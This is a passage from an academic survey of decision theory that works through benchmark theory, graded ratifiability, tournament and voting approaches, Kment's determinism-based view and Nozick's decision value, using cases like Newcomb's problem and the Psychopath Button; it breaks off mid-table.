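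Bassett published a critique of benchmark theory in 2015 but calls the principle "eminently sensible". Robert (2024), in *Expected comparative utility theory*, quotes him with approval and builds a different theory on the same principle. The principle is unlikely to persuade a committed one-boxer, though, because it rules out the comparison her argument depends on.

### The rule for two options

Write b(s) for the benchmark in state s. The theory ranks acts by their expected comparative value:

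C(x) = Σₛ P(s | x) · [u(x, s) − b(s)]

When there are two options, Wedgwood sets the benchmark, b(s), halfway between their values in each state s. The benchmark matters only because the probabilities of the states can vary from act to act. If they did not, subtracting b(s) would lower every act's score by the same amount, and the theory would agree with both CDT and EDT. The theory departs from EDT because b(s) is higher in states where the options are better. If b(s) were the same in every state, the theory would be EDT with a constant subtracted.

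In Newcomb's problem the benchmark is $1,000,500 if the million is there and $500 if it is not. The comparative values are:

| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | −$500 | −$500 |
| Take both boxes | +$500 | +$500 |

So C(one box) is −$500 and C(both boxes) is +$500, however accurate the predictor is. Likewise, in the smoking lesion, smoking is worth 10 more whichever genes the agent has, so it scores +5 and abstaining scores −5. With only two options, an act that does better in every state always scores higher.

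In the Psychopath Button, the benchmark is −45 if the agent is a psychopath and +5 if she is not:

| | She is a psychopath | She is not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −45 | +5 |
| Do not press | +45 | −5 |

If her choice is conclusive evidence, C(press) is −45 and C(do not press) is −5, so she should not press the button. (Wedgwood's online draft switches from −90 to −100 for her death in these tables, which makes C(press) −50 but doesn't change the verdict.) Both scores are negative because each act looks worse than the other on the supposition that she chooses it, by 90 for pressing and by 10 for not pressing. On this theory, she should risk the smaller mistake. With two options, the theory is equivalent to graded ratifiability. Gallow offers a related argument for graded ratifiability, about the kinds of news an act can bring.

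In the original Death in Damascus case, the two options tie. If survival is worth 10 and the appointment book is 90 percent reliable, going to either city scores −4. Benchmark theory therefore permits both options and does not treat the case as a paradox.

Wedgwood chose the midpoint after considering two more extreme benchmarks. If the benchmark is the best value available in each state, the agent minimises expected regret. This rule fails in Skyrms's nice demon case, where the demon pays 1 or 2 units, depending on the act, if he has predicted it correctly. Each act is the best one on the supposition that the agent chooses it, so both have zero regret and the rule does not favour the act that pays 2. If the benchmark is the worst value available in each state, the agent maximises what Wedgwood calls relief. This rule favours the act that pays 2, but it scores both acts in the Psychopath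 Button at zero. The midpoint separates the acts in both cases, with scores of +0.5 and +1 in the demon case.

### Left and Right

Choices with more options cause trouble. Wedgwood introduces the difficulty with a predictor who has filled two boxes, of which the agent must take exactly one. If the predictor foresaw that she would take Left, Left holds $100 and Right holds $120. If the predictor foresaw Right, Left holds $1,000 and Right holds $500. The benchmarks are $110 and $750, which gives these comparative values:

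| | Left foreseen | Right foreseen |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | −$10 | +$250 |
| Take Right | +$10 | −$250 |

If the predictor is reliable, Left scores −$10 and Right scores −$250, so the agent should take Left. People who take Left leave with $100, while people who take Right leave with $500. Wedgwood accepts the verdict and thinks choosing Right would be managing the news, but he reports that many of the philosophers he asked disagreed. The simple form of CDT also favours Left unless the agent is more than about 96 percent sure that the predictor predicted Left.

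With more than two options, the obvious benchmark, the average value of them all, depends partly on acts the agent would never perform. For example, she could commit a crime that is certain to get her arrested, or give all her money to the politician she most despises. Wedgwood stipulates that a large number of such acts lower the benchmark so much that Left scores $100,099 and Right scores $100,500. By this benchmark, she should then take Right, although the only change is that these acts have been included in the average.

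The reversal does not need large numbers. Suppose she has n extra options, each worth the same amount in both states. Then:

C(Right) − C(Left) = 400 − 1,280/(n + 2)

With no extra options, Right is $240 behind. With one, it is about $27 behind, and with two, it is $80 ahead. How bad the extra options are makes no difference. Averaging them in brings the two benchmarks closer, and as the gap shrinks, the theory comes to resemble EDT, under which Right is $400 better.

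Even in Newcomb's problem, adding an option to walk away with nothing makes the benchmark theory support one-boxing, although it was designed to support two-boxing. The average payoff of the three options is $667,000 if the million is there and about $333 if it is not. With the 99 percent predictor, taking one box scores about $329,667 and taking both boxes scores $4,000.

### Which options set the benchmark

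Wedgwood solves this by excluding any option that the agent is virtually certain she will never choose. He also excludes any option that another weakly dominates, meaning that the other is never worse and is better in at least one state. The benchmark is the average value of the remaining options. The option of walking away from Newcomb's boxes then has no effect on the benchmark, since taking both boxes dominates it.

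This version also handles the Frustrater well. The agent can take a $40 envelope or one of two boxes, and the Frustrater divides $100 between the boxes so that whichever box the agent takes is empty. No option dominates another, and the benchmark is always about $46.67. Each box scores about −$46.67 and the envelope scores about −$6.67, so benchmark theory recommends taking the envelope, which CDT never permits.

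The online draft also offers another proposal. After the same exclusions, the agent considers a range of benchmarks, one for the average of each possible set of the remaining options. She eliminates any option that is worse than some other on every benchmark in the range, and repeats this until she can eliminate no more. All the options that remain are rational. But this would undo the result in the Psychopath Button. If the benchmark is set by pressing alone, it is −90 in one state and +10 in the other, so pressing scores 0 and not pressing scores −10. Pressing is therefore not eliminated, and the theory permits it. Wedgwood's 2013 version, published in the journal *Synthese*, uses an average. According to Robert, it first leaves out every dominated option, along with any others that do not merit serious consideration.

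Robert objects that an average measures the wrong thing even when the agent knows what will happen. Suppose she has one option worth 100 and two alternatives worth −100 each. In a second choice, the best option is still worth 100, but the alternatives are worth −500 and 99. She could then pass up the best option and lose only 1, so Robert thinks she has a weaker case for choosing it. But measured against the average of all three options, the best one scores about 133 in the first choice and about 200 in the second. If she first excludes the dominated alternatives, it scores zero in both. These differences don't change which option she should take in either choice, but the size of the scores matters when she is uncertain, because benchmark theory adds them up across states.

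### Three boxes

Wedgwood gives another example to show that his theory must sometimes let a new option affect the ranking of the old ones. There are three boxes and two states, and the agent's choice of box is strong evidence about the state:

| | Value in state 1 | Value in state 2 | Probability of state 1 if she takes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | $0 | $900 | 0.1 |
| Box B | $2,000 | $0 | 0.1 |
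| Box C | $0 | $1,800 | 0.9 |

Consider the choice between A and B alone. The benchmarks are $1,000 and $450, so A scores 0.1 × (−1,000) + 0.9 × 450 = +$305, and B scores −$305. The same method settles the other pairs:

| Boxes available | Scores | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A +$305, B −$305 | A |
| B and C | B −$710, C −$810 | B |
| A and C | A −$405, C +$45 | C |

When all three boxes are available, any box the theory selects is one that it rejects in a direct comparison with another. Selecting A, for example, conflicts with the preference for C over A.

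Benchmark theory violates the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. In the form Wedgwood discusses, this principle requires the ranking of two options to stay the same whether or not a third is available. Someone who chooses fish over steak, then switches to steak on learning that chicken is also available, seems to have made a mistake.

Wedgwood replies that he sees no reason to accept the principle. A choice between A and B is a different situation from a choice among A, B and C, and nobody can be in both at once. If rational choice depends on how all the available options compare, a change in the options can properly change the ranking. He accepts a weaker requirement, that an agent who considers only some of her options in a situation should rank them as she would if she considered them all. His theory meets this requirement because the situation fixes the benchmark.

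The example supports Wedgwood's theory less well once he applies his own exclusions. Box C is as good as Box A in state 1 and better in state 2, so it weakly dominates Box A. If the agent excludes A from the three-way choice, only B and C remain, and B wins. She takes A when the options are A and B, but switches to B when C is added, even though she does not take C. By Wedgwood's probabilities, someone who takes B should expect $200, while someone who takes A should expect $810. Without the exclusion, the average benchmark would select A.

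Bassett argues that benchmark theory both relies on and violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Wedgwood appeals to something like this principle when he objects that terrible options should not affect the choice between Left and Right, but he rejects it in the three-box case. Wedgwood's answer is that only options worth taking seriously should affect the ranking. This is consistent, but it depends heavily on having a reason, independent of the verdicts he wants, for dismissing an option.

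Bassett finds no such reason for excluding weakly dominated options, and he thinks the exclusion may conflict with game theory. For example, in a game where two players each choose "up" or "down", each gets $1 if both choose "up" and nothing otherwise. Standard game theory counts both choosing "down" as an equilibrium, because neither player would gain by changing alone. Yet "up" weakly dominates "down", so Wedgwood's rule would remove "down" before either player began to deliberate. Wedgwood justifies the rule on the grounds that a dominated option loses every direct comparison with the option that dominates it, given that every state has some probability. But that does not make the dominated option irrelevant to a choice among three, as the next cases show.

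### Schwarz's counterexamples

In *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory*, Schwarz agrees with Wedgwood that a new option may sometimes change the ranking of the others, but objects that benchmark theory allows this even where the new option plainly should not matter. He adds an act X to the Psychopath Button, worth −210 if the agent is a psychopath and −10 if she is not. The benchmarks become −100 and 0. Pressing now scores −90 − (−100) = +10 and not pressing scores 0, so under benchmark theory, adding a terrible third option makes it rational to press.

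Both other acts dominate X, so Wedgwood can exclude it. Schwarz credits Briggs (2010), in *Decision-theoretic paradoxes as voting paradoxes*, with the natural reply, which is to add a state of negligible probability in which X does better than the other acts. Then nothing dominates X, but the scores hardly change and pressing still wins. Wedgwood also cannot exclude X by appealing to the agent's certainty that she won't choose it, since we can suppose that she has some doubt. If he assumed that she is always certain not to choose irrationally, he would need to know which acts were irrational before he could apply the theory.

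He might broaden the exclusion to options that are *almost* dominated, meaning that another option does better in every state that is not extremely unlikely. In the Psychopath Button, though, which states are unlikely depends on the act. If the agent presses, not pressing is almost certainly better, and if she does not press, pressing is almost certainly better. A test that used these conditional probabilities would exclude both acts.

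Schwarz also questions why dominated options should go at all. In Newcomb's problem, Wedgwood calculates a benchmark from both acts, although taking two boxes dominates taking one. By his official rule the agent has only one option there and the calculation has nothing to compare. And a dominated option can come first by benchmark theory's own formula. Suppose that the agent can press a red button, a green button or neither, and that a duplicate in another room, who will almost certainly choose as she does, faces the same options. Her payoffs depend on what the duplicate does:

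| | Duplicate presses red | Duplicate presses green | Duplicate presses neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $5 | $30 | $200 |
| Green | $55 | $0 | $40 |
| Neither | $60 | $60 | $60 |

The benchmarks are $40, $30 and $100. If she treats the duplicate as certain to match her, red scores −$35, green scores −$30 and neither scores −$40. With all three options included, the theory recommends green, although pressing neither guarantees $60, and green always pays less.

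Excluding green in advance prevents this but does not give a sensible answer. With red and neither left, the benchmarks are $32.50 if the duplicate presses red and $130 if the duplicate presses neither. Pressing red scores −$27.50 and pressing neither scores −$70. On this theory, the agent should therefore press red and almost certainly get $5, when she could have had a guaranteed $60. A benchmark theorist can reply, as Wedgwood does about the Left box, that someone who presses neither could almost certainly have had $140 more. That is true, but it is harder to accept as a defence here, because choosing Right could look like an attempt to secure good news about the boxes, whereas the $60 is the same whatever the duplicate does.

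In another of Schwarz's cases, no option dominates any other:

| | Duplicate presses red | Duplicate presses green | Duplicate presses neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| Green | $5 | $5 | −$40 |
| Neither | $0 | $10 | $0 |

Red is the only ratifiable option, and EDT recommends it. Benchmark theory scores red at +$5, green at $0 and neither at +$10, so it recommends pressing neither, which will almost certainly pay nothing. Pressing neither scores highest because the $40 loss from green lowers the average to −$10 in the state where the duplicate presses neither, even though red would have paid $10 in that state. In a close variant, where red and green each pay $10 if the duplicate presses the same button, the theory again recommends pressing neither and getting nothing. Wedgwood's rule about dominated options does not change the recommendation in either case.

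The averaging causes this problem, and a benchmark theorist could give it up. Robert's theory compares each option with its best alternative in each state, but weights the states by their unconditional probabilities. If Wedgwood adopted this comparison and kept his conditional probabilities, red would score +$5, green −$5 and neither −$10, so the agent would press red. Adding X to the Psychopath Button would no longer make pressing rational. However, the revised rule would choose Box A from Wedgwood's three boxes, even though Box C weakly dominates it, and would still choose red's $5 over the guaranteed $60.

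Schwarz's simplest case has only two options, so the method of averaging is not at issue. It changes the Psychopath Button by raising the value of a world without psychopaths from +10 to +100 for an agent who is not one herself. The benchmarks are now −45 and +50. Pressing scores −45 and not pressing scores −50, so benchmark theory recommends pressing. Schwarz is not sure that pressing is wrong even in the original case. Insofar as it seems wrong to him, it is because pressing is virtually guaranteed to kill the agent, which is equally true at the higher payoff.

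A benchmark theorist cannot appeal to an exclusion here, so she has to accept the verdict. She can point out that an agent who refrains almost certainly passes up a gain of 100, which is more than the 90 that an agent who presses would have saved by refraining. Someone who still thinks the agent should not press the button has to give weight to the fact that people who press it die and people who refrain live. That compares how well people do in different states of nature, which Gandalf's principle forbids.

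## Comparing options on the supposition that each is chosen

An agent with only two options does not need a benchmark. She can suppose that she has chosen the first and work out how much better or worse it looks than the second, then do the same for the second, and compare the results. David Barnett, Dmitri Gallow and Abelard Podgorski all defend this rule for two options but disagree about what to do when there are more.

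### The rule for two options

The rule compares conditional utilities, in which the subscript marks the act that the agent supposes she has chosen. Let

R(x, y) = U_x(x) − U_x(y)

R(x, y) is positive if someone who has settled on x still thinks x is better than y, and negative if she then wishes she had chosen y. An act is ratifiable if its R is at least zero against every alternative. Jeffrey's test depends only on whether R is negative, whereas the new rule depends on how large R is: choose x over y if R(x, y) is greater than R(y, x). Barnett calls the approach *graded ratifiability*. Gallow, in *It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best*, uses Jack Spencer's name for the rule, *MaxRat*.

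Wedgwood's theory gives the same ranking of two options. His benchmark in each state is halfway between their values, so:

C(x) = Σₛ P(s | x) · [u(x, s) − ½(u(x, s) + u(y, s))]

= ½ Σₛ P(s | x) · [u(x, s) − u(y, s)] = ½ R(x, y)

Each option's score is half its R, so graded ratifiability recommends two-boxing and not pressing the psychopath button. It also shares benchmark theory's less appealing verdicts, such as pressing the button in Schwarz's version of the case, where a world without psychopaths is worth 100.

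The rule does more for the traveller in Gallow's version of Death in Damascus, where Death is right 90 percent of the time about people who go to Damascus and 60 percent about people who go to Aleppo. With survival worth 10, the values are:

| Supposing he goes to | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| Damascus | 9 | 1 | −8 |

Whichever city he chooses, he will think that the other would have been better, but the expected mistake is smaller if he goes to Aleppo. The rule therefore recommends Aleppo. The calculation does not use how likely he thinks he is to choose each city, so the advice, unlike CDT's, stays the same however confident he becomes that he is going to Aleppo.

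Gallow also considers the opposite kind of case, in which a fairy godmother leaves cake in the city where she predicts the traveller will go, with the same rates of success. If cake is worth 10, R is +2 for Aleppo and +8 for Damascus, so he should go to Damascus. CDT recommends Aleppo if he starts out more than 80 percent confident that he will go there. Gallow thinks even the number of roads could produce this result. Suppose five equally good roads lead to Aleppo and one leads to Damascus. If the traveller thinks he is equally likely to take any of them, his probability of going to Aleppo is five sixths, so CDT favours each road to Aleppo. It would have favoured Damascus if there had been only one road to each city.

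Gallow argues for the rule by distinguishing two kinds of news that an act can bring. An act can be evidence about how good things already are, such as whether there is a million in the opaque box, and Gallow agrees with causalists that this is no reason to choose it. But an act can also be evidence about how much good it will do compared with the alternative. Gallow calls this *improvement news* and thinks an agent should take it into account. In Newcomb's problem the improvement news never varies, because two-boxing always adds the same amount. It does vary in Damascus, where a traveller who follows CDT ignores it until he has nearly made up his mind.

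Podgorski (2022), in *Tournament Decision Theory*, reaches the same rule from a more general problem, that a decision sometimes affects the standard by which the agent should judge it. Suppose a couple care especially about the good of their own child and must choose which of two children to adopt. Whichever child they adopt, that child's good will have special weight, so each choice brings its own standard for comparing the options. Neither standard has a better claim than the other, so Podgorski proposes using both. An option wins if it is better by both standards, and if the standards disagree, the option that is better by the larger margin wins.

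When each option looks better on the supposition that it is chosen, the rule can seem too demanding. In one of Podgorski's examples, a predictor put $10,000 in box A if he foresaw that the agent would take it. If he foresaw that she would take box B, he put $1,000 in it and paid $1,000,000 into her bank account. R is $10,000 for A and $1,000 for B, so under the rule she should take A, although people who take B end up far richer. Podgorski replies that the only argument for B is that taking it would be good news about the bank account. He notes that Bassett finds both choices rational in a case of this kind, and that one could amend the rule to permit both options whenever both are ratifiable. But the amended rule would also permit the traveller to go to Aleppo for a 60 percent chance of cake when he could have had a 90 percent chance in Damascus. Spencer (2023), in *Can It Be Irrational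 to Knowingly Choose the Best?*, makes the related objection that the rule can forbid an agent to take an option she knows to be her best.

### Future selves as voters

With three options there are three suppositions, and each gives its own ranking of the options. *Decision-theoretic paradoxes as voting paradoxes*, by R. A. Briggs, treats the problem as an election. The voters are the agent's possible future selves, one for each option she might choose, and each assesses the options by the credences she would then have. A decision theory is a rule for combining their votes. CDT counts every vote, weighted by the probability that the agent will become the self who casts it. EDT uses only each self's estimate of how well she will do with the option she chose.

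Briggs proves that no such rule can satisfy two attractive principles. As Podgorski restates them, they are:

1. If every future self values A at least as highly as B, and at least one values it more highly, then A ranks above B.
2. The ranking of A and B depends only on the self who chooses A and the self who chooses B.

The second principle is attractive because someone deciding between A and B seems to have no reason to care what she would think if she did something else. A case that Gallow uses for another purpose shows how the two conflict. There are three boxes, and a predictor who is practically never wrong has put $100 in one of them:

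| | P foreseen | Q foreseen | R foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take P | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Take Q | $0 | $0 | $100 |
| Take R | $100 | $0 | $0 |

The self who takes P thinks P and Q are equally good, since both are empty, and the self who takes Q thinks P is better. Only the self who takes R prefers Q. If we change what the boxes hold in the case where the predictor foresaw R, so that P and Q are equally good there too, then P ranks above Q by the first principle. But by the second principle, this change cannot affect how P and Q rank against each other, so P must have ranked above Q before it too. The same argument puts Q above R and R above P, which is impossible in a single ranking.

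Every theory therefore has to give up one of the principles. CDT keeps the first, provided the agent gives every act some probability, and gives up the second. EDT and benchmark theory without any exclusions keep the second and give up the first. EDT violates the first in Newcomb's problem, where it recommends one-boxing although both future selves think two-boxing is better. Briggs does not think the conflict arises often. In most decisions the future selves all agree, and Briggs thinks the tickle defence extends this agreement to many apparent exceptions.

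Wedgwood excludes dominated options before calculating the benchmark. This stops benchmark theory from choosing them, but in Briggs's terms the theory then gives up the second principle as well. Suppose that the state added to keep Schwarz's terrible act X from being dominated has positive probability only if the agent does X. Adding it changes the theory's advice from refraining to pressing, although nothing has changed for the self who presses or the self who refrains.

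Podgorski also objects that the exclusion is too easy a remedy, because an evidentialist could use it to avoid one-boxing. It gets the order of explanation wrong as well. People can safely ignore absurd options because a sensible method would reach the same answer with them included, but benchmark theory needs to exclude them because including them can change its answer.

Podgorski proves a further result about theories that give every option an overall score. Suppose that adding a third option never changes which of the other two scores higher. The comparison of A with B can then depend only on U_A(A), U_A(B), U_B(B) and U_B(A). Let C be a third option that is exactly as good as A, both on the supposition that the agent chooses A and on the supposition that she chooses C. By symmetry A and C must tie, so B must compare with C exactly as it compares with A. But U_A(B) and U_B(A) can take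 any values, and the corresponding numbers for C, U_C(B) and U_B(C), can take different ones, so these numbers cannot affect the comparison. It can therefore depend only on U_A(A) and U_B(B), which are what EDT compares. Anyone who accepts the two-option rule must either let third options make a difference or reject overall scores of this kind.

### Three responses to a cycle

Barnett, Gallow and Podgorski all compare the options in pairs. The difficulty is that the pairwise results can form a cycle, as in another of Gallow's examples. The predictor has again filled one of three boxes. If he foresaw P he put $50 in R, if he foresaw Q he put $150 in P, and if he foresaw R he put $100 in Q. He is right 80 percent of the time, and his mistakes fall equally on the other two boxes. The expected values are:

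| | Supposing she takes P | Supposing she takes Q | Supposing she takes R |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | $15 | $120 | $15 |
| Q | $10 | $10 | $80 |
| R | $40 | $5 | $5 |

Comparing P with Q means subtracting within the first two columns. R(P, Q) is +5 and R(Q, P) is −110, so P beats Q by 115. Similarly, R(Q, R) is +5 and R(R, Q) is −75, so Q beats R by 80. R(R, P) is −10 and R(P, R) is −25, so R beats P by 15.

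On Barnett's view, as Gallow describes it, the agent should prefer P to Q, Q to R and R to P, because her preference between any two options should be the one she would have if they were the only two. Podgorski adds that Barnett does not turn these preferences into a theory of what the agent ought to do. The view is consistent, but it leaves open which of the three boxes she should choose.

Gallow thinks that preferences of this kind are irrational, and probably impossible. On his view, each pairwise result gives the agent a reason to prefer one option to another, and the margin measures the reason's strength. She should go through the results from the largest margin to the smallest, accepting each unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. Here she accepts P over Q and Q over R but rejects R over P, so she should take P. If two margins are equal, she considers the acceptable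 ways of ordering the tied results, and an option is permissible if it comes first under at least one of them. When each box beats the next by the same amount, all three are permissible. Gallow adapted the procedure from a voting method that Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987.

Podgorski compares the options to teams in a sports league where every team plays every other. Each match consists of two games, one on each team's home ground, and the combined score decides the winner. Playing on an option's home ground corresponds to supposing that the agent chooses that option. After the matches, only who beat whom matters, not by how much. Podgorski considers several ways of picking the overall winners from these results and illustrates with the *top cycle*, the smallest group of options whose members each beat every option outside it. In the last example, all three boxes belong to the top cycle,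 so the agent may take any of them.

Gallow and Podgorski agree that if one option beats each of the others in pairwise comparison, the agent should choose it. Suppose a traveller can pay $1 for a coin whose fall Death cannot predict. If she buys it, she expects that she would have done $1 better by going straight to either city. If she goes straight to a city, she expects that she would have done $499 better by buying the coin. The second difference is larger, so the coin beats both cities and she should buy it. Schwarz's act X causes no problem either, because it loses to both pressing and refraining and does not affect the comparison between them.

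Third options can still matter when they are part of a cycle. Podgorski discusses a case from Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden in which a perfectly reliable demon has filled three crates according to which one he foresaw the agent taking. If he foresaw A, then A is worth 1,000, B is worth 1,001 and C is empty. If he foresaw B, C is worth 1 and the others are empty. If he foresaw C, all three are empty. B beats A by 1, C beats B by 1 and A beats C by 1,000. All three crates are in the top cycle, so any of them is permissible. If C were unavailable, the agent would have to take B, so adding C makes it permissible to take A. Podgorski finds this tolerable in such a puzzling case, and better than permitting only C, as Hare and Hedden think CDT must. Gallow's procedure permits A or B but not C.

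Schwarz's example of the duplicate and the red and green buttons, in which pressing neither guarantees $60, is harder for both theories. With the payoffs given earlier, red beats neither by 85, neither beats green by 80, and green beats red by 20. Gallow's procedure discards the last result and recommends red, as benchmark theory did when green was excluded, although red will almost certainly pay $5. The top cycle permits all three options, including green, although green always pays less than pressing neither. Comparing options in pairs removes the distortions that came from averaging, but it can still favor an option over a safe $60 because that option would have paid $200 in a state the agent is almost certainly not in.

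### When a dominated act comes first

With two options, graded ratifiability never selects a causally dominated act, but Gallow's extension to more options can. In his example, which comes from Spencer and Wells, an agent points to a black box or a white box and receives its contents. A predictor has put $100 in the box he predicted she would not choose. If she points with her left hand, his prediction is certain to be correct. If she points with her right hand, it is no more accurate than a coin toss, but she must pay a small fee, say $1.

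Pointing to the black box with the right hand pays $1 less than pointing to it with the left, whatever the predictor has done. The same is true of the white box. Yet a left-handed pointer always gets nothing, while a right-handed pointer gets $49 on average. The pairwise results form a cycle of four:

| Winner | Loser | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Black, right hand | White, left hand | 98 |
| White, right hand | Black, left hand | 98 |
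| Black, left hand | Black, right hand | 2 |
| White, left hand | White, right hand | 2 |

Gallow's agent accepts the two large margins. She can then accept only one of the small ones, because accepting both would complete the cycle. Which one she accepts determines which right-hand option comes first, so both right-hand options are permissible and neither left-hand option is. Gallow's theory therefore recommends a causally dominated act.

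Gallow agrees that being dominated always counts against an act, but he argues that in this case something equally damaging counts against the acts that dominate. Someone who points to the black box with her left hand is certain that the white one would have been better. He compares the case to one in which God asks a person to name a number and gives her that many days in heaven. Every choice is worse than some other, so Gallow concludes that being worse than another option cannot show that any particular choice is irrational.

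A committed causalist can reply that the two complaints differ. Whichever box the agent picks, pointing with her left hand is certainly better than pointing with her right, whereas she learns that the other box is better only by treating her choice as evidence. Gallow has already rejected that distinction where the evidence is about how much good an act will do, so the disagreement stems from his two kinds of news. The verdict also depends on his use of margins. A theory built on the top cycle, which contains all four options, permits the agent to point with her left hand at a box she can be certain is empty.

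Gallow's theory also departs from ratifiability in its original sense. In Skyrms's example of two filled boxes and a guaranteed cent, taking the cent is the only ratifiable act, but Gallow's theory ranks it below both boxes. Someone who opens either box expects to have gained at least 99 cents by not taking the cent, while someone who takes the cent expects to have gained only that cent.

### Stability and the Sure Thing Principle

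One attraction of all these theories is that their advice stays the same while the agent makes up her mind. Gallow, in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, proves that any plausible theory with this feature must violate a principle that CDT satisfies. The proof uses four conditions:

- A theory is *stable* if it can rank the options from the payoffs in each state and the probability of each state given each act, without using act probabilities. The ranking must be complete and free of cycles.
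- The *Sure Thing Principle*, which Gallow adapts from Leonard Savage, concerns a proposition E that the agent's choice does not affect. If A and B are equally rational on the supposition that E is false, then A is at least as rational as B overall if and only if it is at least as rational on the supposition that E is true.
- An option is *universally uniformly dominated* if, for each alternative, there is some value that the option always falls short of and the alternative always exceeds. The condition is that such an option is irrational. Even an evidentialist can agree, because one-boxing in Newcomb's problem is not dominated in this way: it can pay $1,000,000 and two-boxing can pay $1,000.
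- *Risk neutrality* applies to agents who neither seek nor avoid risk. For them, a theory should treat an expected amount like a known amount of the same size, so only the conditional utilities matter.

The proof works by finding two decisions that have the same conditional utilities but that the Sure Thing Principle treats differently. Here is the first, with a probability of 0.2 for the state that is independent of the agent's choice:

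| | Independent state | A foreseen | B foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pays | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B pays | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability given A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Probability given B | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

If the independent state obtains, A yields 1 and B yields 0, so A is the rational choice. If it does not obtain, whichever act the agent chooses yields 0, and the other would have yielded 1. The two acts are then symmetrical, so they are equally rational. By the Sure Thing Principle, A is therefore more rational overall.

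In the second decision, one state makes the choice irrelevant:

| | Irrelevant state | A foreseen | B foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pays | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| B pays | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability given A | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Probability given B | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the irrelevant state obtains, both acts have equally good outcomes. If it does not, the agent faces the same symmetrical situation as before. The Sure Thing Principle then implies that A and B are equally rational overall.

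But the two decisions have the same conditional utilities. In both, U_A(A) is 0.2, U_A(B) is 0.8, U_B(A) is 1 and U_B(B) is 0. A stable theory that respects risk neutrality must therefore rank A and B the same way in both, which violates the Sure Thing Principle.

Graded ratifiability prefers A both times, since R is −0.6 for A and −1 for B, so it violates the Sure Thing Principle in the second decision. If she chooses A, it is 40 percent likely that the choice does not matter, which reduces the mistake she should expect to be making. A causalist will regard this as another way of managing the news, because choosing A does not cause the state in which the choice does not matter. Gallow counts it as improvement news and therefore as a proper reason to choose A. The proof does not settle whether the causalist or Gallow is right, but it rules out a theory that is stable and also satisfies the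 Sure Thing Principle. Adding deliberation to CDT does not preserve the principle. Gallow notes that Arntzenius's theory counts as stable and violates it, and that the theories of Skyrms and Joyce violate it too, although they are not stable by Gallow's definition.

### Kment's appeal to determinism

Graded ratifiability still divides the possibilities into states of nature and compares the acts within each one. Some cases that Arif Ahmed devised cast doubt on this step. In one of them, the agent is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything she does, and she must either raise her arm or keep it down. Her payoff depends on whether the state of the world yesterday, together with the laws, made it inevitable that she would keep it down:

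| | Keeping it down was inevitable | It was not |
|---|---|---|
| Raise her arm | +$10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | +$1 | −$10 |

She cannot affect the past or the laws, so CDT gives the first column the same probability p for both acts. Raising her arm is worth 11p − 1 and keeping it down is worth 11p − 10, so raising it is $9 better. Graded ratifiability gives the same ranking, since R is +9 for raising her arm and −9 for keeping it down. But if she raises her arm, keeping it down was not inevitable and she loses $1, while if she keeps it down, that was inevitable and she wins $1. She knows this in advance, so raising her arm looks foolish.

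Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, argues that CDT goes wrong here by counting possibilities that the agent can rule out. She knows that yesterday's events and the laws settle whether she raises her arm, and her choice does not affect this fact. She should therefore hold it fixed when she evaluates each option. She can then rule out raising her arm and collecting the $10, because she would be doing something that the past and the laws had made impossible. CDT nevertheless includes the $10 in the value of raising her arm.

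Kment proposes evaluating each act by what would happen if it were combined with all the facts that the choice does not affect, assuming the combination is possible. If those facts leave an agent's choice open, they are compatible with every option, and she can average over the ways they might be, using the same probabilities for each act, as in CDT. If they determine her choice, they are compatible with only one option. Supposing that she takes a particular option then gives her information about the facts, so she should use EDT. An agent who is unsure which case she is in should take a weighted average of the two evaluations, with weights that depend on her beliefs about this.

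On Kment's theory, an agent in Newcomb's problem who thinks that nothing beyond her influence determines her choice takes both boxes, as causalists recommend. An agent who is certain that the past determines her choice evaluates the boxes as an evidentialist does and takes one. Kment accepts that his theory disagrees with CDT about some versions of the problem and that he must therefore restrict the principle of causal dominance. A great deal then depends on whether the laws of nature are deterministic, which most people facing the boxes would not think relevant.

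Kment thinks Egan's cases and those of Spencer and Wells reveal a different fault in CDT, and he does not offer his account as an answer to them. On his account, someone who believes that nothing outside her influence settles whether she will press the psychopath button would still evaluate pressing by CDT's formula, and would press it if she thought she was unlikely to be a psychopath.

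## Combining causal and evidential considerations

Kment combines a causal and an evidential evaluation, with weights that depend on whether the agent thinks something has already determined her choice. Robert Nozick had proposed a simpler combination in his 1993 book *The Nature of Rationality*. He thought causal and evidential reasoning are both legitimate in every choice, so an agent should always give some weight to each.

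### Nozick's decision value

Nozick also counted a third consideration, *symbolic utility*. An act can matter to someone because of what it stands for, apart from anything it causes or indicates. Cooperating with another person, for instance, might symbolise being a cooperative sort of person. Nozick kept this separate because it does not behave like an expected value: a 50 percent chance of reaching a goal need not have half the symbolic value of reaching it. If S(x) is the symbolic utility of x, the *decision value* of x is:

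DV(x) = w_c · U(x) + w_e · V(x) + w_s · S(x)

The agent should choose the act with the highest decision value. This rule leaves a lot open because Nozick had no developed theory of symbolic utility. The formula has more definite implications without the symbolic term.

Nozick supported the proposal with an observation about Newcomb's problem. Many people who take both boxes when the transparent one holds $1,000 change their minds if it holds only $1, and many one-boxers change theirs if it holds nearly as much as the opaque box might. CDT cannot explain the first change, because it recommends two-boxing however little the transparent box holds. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, EDT recommends one-boxing when the transparent box holds less than $980,000 and two-boxing when it holds more.

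A weighted sum can change its advice anywhere below that point. Let w be the weight on EDT and 1 − w the weight on CDT. If p is the predictor's accuracy, M the large prize and L the small one, then:

V(one box) − V(both boxes) = (2p − 1)M − L

U(one box) − U(both boxes) = −L

Multiplying the first difference by w and the second by 1 − w, and adding the results, gives w(2p − 1)M − L. The agent should therefore take one box if w(2p − 1)M > L. For a 99 percent predictor and a prize of $1,000,000:

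| Sum in the small box | Weight on EDT needed for one-boxing |
|---|---|
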